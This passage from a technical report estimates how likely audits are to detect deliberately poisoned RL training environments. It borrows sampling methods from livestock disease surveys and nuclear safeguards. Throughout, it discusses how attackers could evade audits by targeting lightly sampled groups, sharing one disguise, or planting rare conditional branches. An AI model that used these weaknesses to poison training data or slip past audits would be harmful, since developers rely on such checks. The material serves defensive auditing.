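In the worked example, five of the 500 environments are poisoned, and the auditor opens 50 of the 500 and checks 20 instances in each. If a is 1, c is 0.5 and 2% of a bad environment's instances are poisoned, then h is 0.33 and H is 0.67. The detection probability is about 29%, compared with 23% for the code reading alone and 16% for the instance checks alone. Even with perfect checks it could not exceed 41%, because that is the chance that at least one of the 50 opened environments is poisoned.

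The formula can also give the number of environments needed for a chosen chance of detection. For a 95% chance, the auditor would have to apply both checks to about 340 environments, or the code reading alone to about 450. Checking 20 instances per environment without reading the code would give only an 87% chance, even across all 500 environments.

### Where the checks fail together

The code reading and the instance checks cover the same 50 environments, so they share the risk that none of those is poisoned. Their results therefore can't be combined as 1 − (1 − 0.23)(1 − 0.16), or 35%, which would be right if the auditor checked instances in a second random set of environments. Sergeant gives two corrections for surveys that visit the same herds twice. One is to combine the results herd by herd first, as the formula for H does. The other is to lower the probability that a herd is infected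 after its first clean result. In the example, an environment has a 1% chance of being poisoned before anyone reads its code and about 0.5% after a clean reading, so the instance checks that follow are less likely to find poisoning.

The formula for H still assumes that the two checks miss independently, but they may not. Suppose the same language model reads the code and then writes the wrong answers for the instance checks. If it overlooks a condition in the code, it is unlikely to write an answer that meets that condition. In the worst case, the instance checks catch only what the code reading already caught, and the detection probability stays at 23%. If the two checks never caught the same environment, the probability would be 35%.

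The same problem affects rollouts of one instance. The 99% figure for 64 rollouts assumes that the reader has an independent chance of catching the poison each time it acts. If the reader instead recognizes the disguised poison either every time it acts in an instance or never, they would catch only 70% of such instances, however many rollouts there were.

A disguise shared between environments matters little in a small audit, because a sample of 50 environments rarely includes two poisoned ones. If the code reader would recognise either all five poisoned environments or none, the 29% chance of detection falls only to 28%. But if the auditor opened all 500 environments, a shared disguise would lower the chance from over 99% to 93%.

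The auditor also needs values for c and s. Mohl and colleagues calculate that measuring a scanner's sensitivity to within roughly 8 percentage points takes about 100 confirmed cases. If one transcript in ten has the flaw, someone must read about 1,000 transcripts to find 100 cases. Planting harmless branches, as described earlier, produces them with less work.

### Surveys that certify freedom from disease

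Veterinary authorities have used such calculations for decades, because trading partners often want evidence that a country's herds are free of a disease. Cameron and Baldock (1998) worked out sample sizes for imperfect tests in *A new probability formula for surveys to substantiate freedom from disease*, and a companion paper extended the method to two stages. Kopacka explains in *FFD*, a guide to software for such surveys, that testing a few animals from a herd amounts to a "herd test" with its own sensitivity. That sensitivity replaces the test sensitivity in the same formula, with herds instead of animals as the units. The audit formula uses h and H in the same way.

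In Kopacka's example, a survey of a country's 15,000 herds must detect a disease with 95% confidence if 0.2% of the herds are infected. A fifth of the animals in an infected herd carry the disease, and the test catches 90% of those. Testing at most seven animals per herd is enough for a herd sensitivity (the chance of detecting an infected herd) of at least 70%, and the survey then needs 2,036 herds. The last step of the audit formula gives the same number.

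Herds differ in size, as environments do. Kopacka compares two sampling schemes for a real list of 15,287 sheep herds. If vets vary the number of animals tested to guarantee 70% sensitivity in every herd, they must sample 2,011 herds. If they test seven animals per herd, or every animal in smaller herds, they must sample 1,630. The second scheme can fall slightly short of its target if the sample contains many large herds, so the software can recalculate the achieved confidence as it draws the sample and add herds until the target is met. An auditor with environments of unequal size could do the same. *A new web application for determining sample size in freedom-from-disease testing* (Green, 2024) provides a more recent tool for exact calculations with imperfect tests.

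The number of herds these surveys need also depends heavily on the assumed test sensitivity. *Lumpy skin disease epidemiological report IV* plans for 106 herds, assuming a sensitivity of 80%. The test had reached 83% in experiments and 75–80% in later field trials, but only 59% in a preliminary field study in Bulgaria. At 59%, the same plan would need 144 herds.

An attacker can choose which environments to poison, and what share of instances, to avoid detection. Infections in livestock are not targeted in this way, and how a disease spreads within a herd gives planners some idea of how many animals will carry it. Even for ordinary diseases, *Review state-of-the-art of output-based methodological approaches for substantiating freedom from infection* warns that three simplifying assumptions usually fail: that the test is perfect, that every animal is equally likely to be infected, and that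 every animal is equally likely to be tested. The standard remedy is a scenario tree, which divides the population into groups with different risks and follows each through the steps of infection and detection. A tree for an audit could branch by supplier, then by kind of poison, then by the checks that might reveal it.

### Crude and precise measurements in nuclear safeguards

International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) inspectors check that states have not secretly removed nuclear material from their declared stocks, and a state can plan its removals to evade those checks. A state that wants enough for a weapon could empty a few containers, take part of the contents of several, or take a little from many. Inspectors call these gross, partial and bias defects and use different measurements for each. Los Alamos National Laboratory's *IAEA Sampling Plan* covers this approach, called multiple-method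 sampling.

An invented example shows why one kind of measurement is not enough. A store holds 1,000 containers with 2 kg of material each, and the inspectors want a 95% chance of detecting the removal of 8 kg:

| Taken from each affected container | Containers affected | Containers to measure | Measurement needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Everything | 4 | 527 | A quick test of whether the material is there |
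| 10% | 40 | 73 | A moderately accurate one |
| 1% | 400 | 8 | A very precise one |

So the inspectors can make many cheap measurements and a few expensive ones, and each set covers a strategy that the other would miss.

An audit of training material can divide its work in a similar way. If an attacker changes a few instances drastically, the auditor needs a quick check that covers many instances. If the attacker shifts many rewards slightly, a small sample will include affected rollouts, but the auditor has to regrade them precisely.

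Pooling the results also helps detect slight shifts. *The effectiveness of sampling plans based on both item-by-item tests* explains that IAEA plans compare each measured item with a threshold, and that a statistic based on the differences across a whole group of items is better at detecting bias defects. Suppose noise alone makes a second grader's scores differ from the verifier's by 0.3 in a typical rollout, and a planted rule adds 0.05 to the reward. The 0.05 would be too small to notice in one rollout, but averaging over 1,000 rollouts reduces the noise to about 0.01, which makes the shift clear. It could still come from an ordinary difference in how the two graders score, so the auditor should check whether it also appears in comparable environments.

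Nuclear safeguards planners know roughly how much material a weapon takes, but there is no agreed minimum for how much poisoned training data an attack takes. The closest figure is the 200 prompts that Guo and colleagues used. Their result shows that 200 can be enough, but fewer might also work.

The planners' assumptions are also simpler than reality. *Consequences of non-zero item variability on the IAEA's inspection sampling plans* examines the case where containers hold different amounts, so the number a state must empty is uncertain. Task instances vary in a similar way, since training uses some far more than others. *Evaluating Safeguards Statistical Assumptions via Stochastic Simulation* (2021) tests the assumption that the state takes the same amount from every affected item, and finds that the effectiveness of partial-defect measurements is more complicated than the standard model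 implies. Auditors could simulate their own sampling plan in the same way. They could pretend that some of their environments are poisoned, run the plan thousands of times, and count how often it detects the poisoning.

### A weak check on every environment

The 41% limit no longer applies if the auditor examines all 500 environments in some way. Suppose an automated code reader recognises 30% of poisoned environments. Running it on all 500 gives an 83% chance of flagging at least one of the five poisoned ones, and adding the detailed audit of 50 environments raises that to 88%. If the reader wrongly flags 5% of the clean environments, someone has to review about 25 false alarms.

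If all five copies of the poison are disguised in the same way, the automated reader has only a 30% chance of finding any of them. The two audits together then have about a 50% chance, still well above the 29% for the detailed audit alone.

### Drawing more from riskier suppliers

An auditor may have reasons to suspect some environments more than others. Suppose 100 of the 500 come from new suppliers, and the auditor thinks each of these is five times as likely to be poisoned as one of the other 400. By a formula in Kopacka's guide, each poisoned environment then has a 56% chance of being in the riskier group. The table shows three ways to choose the 50 environments for the detailed audit:

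| From the riskier 100 | From the other 400 | Detection if the suspicion is right | Detection if all the poison is in the other 400 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 40 | 29% | 29% |
| 40 | 10 | 57% | 8% |
| 50 | 0 | 64% | 0% |

Taking ten environments from the trusted group lowers the chance of detection by seven percentage points if the suspicion is right, but keeps some chance of detection if it is badly wrong. *Using scenario tree modelling for targeted herd sampling* likewise combines a targeted sample with a baseline random one. An audit standard from the International Organization for Standardization (ISO, 2022) reduces sample sizes where prior information justifies more trust. That may suit accidental errors, but it is risky here because an attacker who knows the sampling rule can poison the group that auditors check least.

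Grouping environments by the program that generated them also makes sense. Someone can read each generator once, and the auditor can then sample instances from every generator, including those that produced only a few environments.

### Scanning every rollout and reading some

In two-phase sampling, an auditor applies a quick check to every unit, then a slower one to a sample chosen with known probabilities. Mohl and colleagues used this design to evaluate their scanners. It can also help find poisoned data if the developer has the resources to scan the whole log.

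Suppose the scanner detects poisoned rollouts as well as Claude Sonnet 4.6 detected an accidental flaw, access to the answer, with a sensitivity of 0.42 and a specificity of 0.95. In the worked example, it would flag about 54 of the 128 poisoned rollouts and about 320,000 clean ones. If an auditor reads 10,000 of the flagged rollouts and always recognises a poisoned one, the chance of finding at least one is 82%, compared with 18% for 10,000 random rollouts from the whole log. With GPT-5.4 as the scanner, which is more sensitive but less specific, the chance is 59%, because the poisoned rollouts are mixed with about a million false alarms.

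If the scanner never flags this poison, reading only flagged rollouts has no chance of finding it. Splitting the 10,000 equally between flagged and unflagged rollouts gives a 60% chance if the scanner works as assumed and a 10% chance if it never flags the poison.

The reviewer will not always recognise the poison either. APHIS, the animal health service of the US Department of Agriculture, warns that retesting positives to rule out false alarms lowers the sensitivity of the whole procedure, and that the sample size has to allow for this. If a scanner flags 70% of poisoned rollouts and a reviewer confirms 80% of those, the combined sensitivity, s, is 0.56.

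Two-phase sampling is better known as a way to estimate how common something is. Kim (2026), in *Augmenting Human Evaluation with LLM Judges*, calculates how many human reviews a study needs if a language model has already rated every item. The number depends on R², the share of the variation in human ratings that the model's ratings predict. With an R² of 0.7, 65 human reviews and 2,000 model ratings are as informative as 200 human reviews alone. Each additional model rating reduces the number of human reviews needed by less than the one before, and that number can't fall below 200 × (1 − R²), which is 60 in this example.

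For a flaw in 20% of rollouts, a scanner with Sonnet's sensitivity and specificity would have an R² of about 0.2, so it would cut human reviews by at most a fifth. For the poison in the worked example, R² would be about 0.00006, because nearly all flags would be false alarms. The scanner would still help reviewers choose what to read, but it would barely help them estimate the poison's prevalence.

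Kim also recommends more human reviews for the kinds of item that the model rates less reliably. The savings are modest, at most 13% in the cases Kim examines.

### What to do after a hit

When the detailed audit of 50 environments finds any poison, it finds 1.14 of the five poisoned environments on average. The auditor then has to look for the rest of the poison where it is most likely to be, first in every instance of the same environment, then in the same supplier's other environments and in anything with the same template or author. Statisticians call this adaptive cluster sampling. Under the plan for lumpy skin disease, vets similarly follow up the herd of any animal that tests positive.

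Expanding the audit can make later finds much easier, but it does not make the first one more likely. If one supplier sold all five poisoned environments in the example, along with 15 clean ones, the auditor has only 19 more environments to search after the first find.

The auditor needs a strict rule for when to expand. If 20% of instances are hackable by accident, a sample of 20 will include at least one in 99% of environments, so expanding after any flaw would mean auditing nearly everything. Better reasons to expand are signs of a planted condition, such as a reward that changes with a company's name or an unexplained hash in a grader. The ISO standard includes plans in which auditors draw a second sample and accept the whole batch if the combined number of defects is within a set limit, but for deliberate poison that limit has to be zero.

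Expansion also distorts estimates. An auditor who has read roughly 70 environments and found all five poisoned ones might report that 7% are poisoned, when the true figure is 1%. Only the original random sample gives a fair estimate without a correction.

### Four designs at the same cost

The next comparison gives four designs the same budget. Opening an environment costs 10 units, reading its shared code another 40, checking one instance 1, and scanning one rollout 0.1, including the follow-up of false alarms. The budget is 3,500 units, which is what the earlier audit of 50 environments would cost. It pays for one of these:

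- **Code:** reading the shared code of 70 environments.
- **Instances:** checking 20 instances in each of 116 environments.
- **Rollouts:** scanning 35,000 random rollouts.
- **All three:** reading the code of 30 environments, checking 20 instances in each, and scanning 14,000 random rollouts from the whole log.

The code reader detects half of the poisoned environments, and the scanner detects half of the rollouts that show the poison. The instance check catches every poison that it is able to reveal. As before, five environments are poisoned. The conditional branch and the poisoned instances affect 4 of the 200 instances in each poisoned environment, and the branch acts in 10% of the rollouts from those instances. In the poisoned environments, the model takes the rare action once in 10,000 attempts and encounters the run-time content once in 100. All of these costs and rates are invented.

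| Poison | Code | Instances | Rollouts | All three |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Constant flaw | 30% | 73% | nearly 100% | nearly 100% |
| Conditional branch | 30% | 33% | 30% | 29% |
| Poisoned instance | 0% | 33% | 97% | 78% |
| Rare-action branch | 30% | 0% | 2% | 15% |
| Run-time content | 0% | 0% | 83% | 50% |

These costs make the four designs almost equally good at catching the conditional branch. In the other rows, the designs differ mainly because of what each check can detect. The combined design isn't the outright best in any row, but it has at least a 15% chance of catching each kind of poison, while every other design has a zero or near-zero chance against at least one kind.

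Instance checks add little to the combined design here, provided the scanner can recognise the poisoned prompts. If the auditor dropped the instance checks and read the code of 42 environments instead of 30, the last four figures in the final column would become 30%, 75%, 20% and 50%. However, two of the four safety models that Boisvert and colleagues tested could not recognise the poisoned samples in that study. If the scanner failed in the same way, the rollout design's chance of finding the poisoned prompts would fall from 97% to zero. The combined design would still have a 10% chance, entirely because of the instance checks.

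### What a clean result allows an auditor to claim

The rule of three turns a single clean sample into an upper limit on the poison. For a combined audit, the limit comes from rearranging the last step of the audit formula. With 95% confidence, the number of poisoned environments is below about

ln(0.05) / ln(1 − (m/M)H)

The table applies this to the 50 environments of the worked example and, separately, to 10,000 random rollouts. The sensitivities are those of the last comparison:

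| What the auditor found clean | What the auditor can rule out with 95% confidence |
|---|---|
| Shared code of 50 environments | Recognisable poison in the shared code of 59 or more of the 500 environments |
| 20 instances in each of the 50, if a bad environment has 2% of its instances poisoned | 89 or more poisoned environments, with 356 poisoned instances |
| The same instances, if a bad environment has all of its instances poisoned | 29 or more poisoned environments, with 5,800 poisoned instances |
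| Both the code and the instances, if a branch affects 2% of a bad environment's instances | 44 or more poisoned environments |
| 10,000 rollouts | Poison that acted in more than about 3,800 of the 6.4 million rollouts |

The worked example has only five poisoned environments and 128 poisoned rollouts, so it is compatible with all of these clean results. The 1,000 clean instance checks do not rule out 16 times as many poisoned instances if these are concentrated in fewer environments.

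Each claim covers only the kinds of poison that its check could have revealed, and clean rollouts are evidence only about the policies that produced them. No claim covers an environment altered after the audit.

A developer may instead want to know how likely it is that the pool is free of poison. Calculating this requires an estimate, made before the audit, of the chance that the pool is poisoned. If the developer put the chance of poison like that in the worked example at 10%, a clean audit with a detection probability of 29% would lower it to 7.3%, and one with a detection probability of 95% would lower it to 0.6%.

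New environments then raise the risk again. Sergeant gives a formula for the level at which confidence settles when repeated surveys find no infection but it can return between them. Suppose each quarter's purchases have a 5% chance of bringing in poison, and the developer audits a fresh sample every quarter. If each audit has a 29% chance of detecting poison, confidence that the pool is clean settles at 87%, however many audits come back clean. If the chance of detection is 95%, confidence settles at 99.7%.
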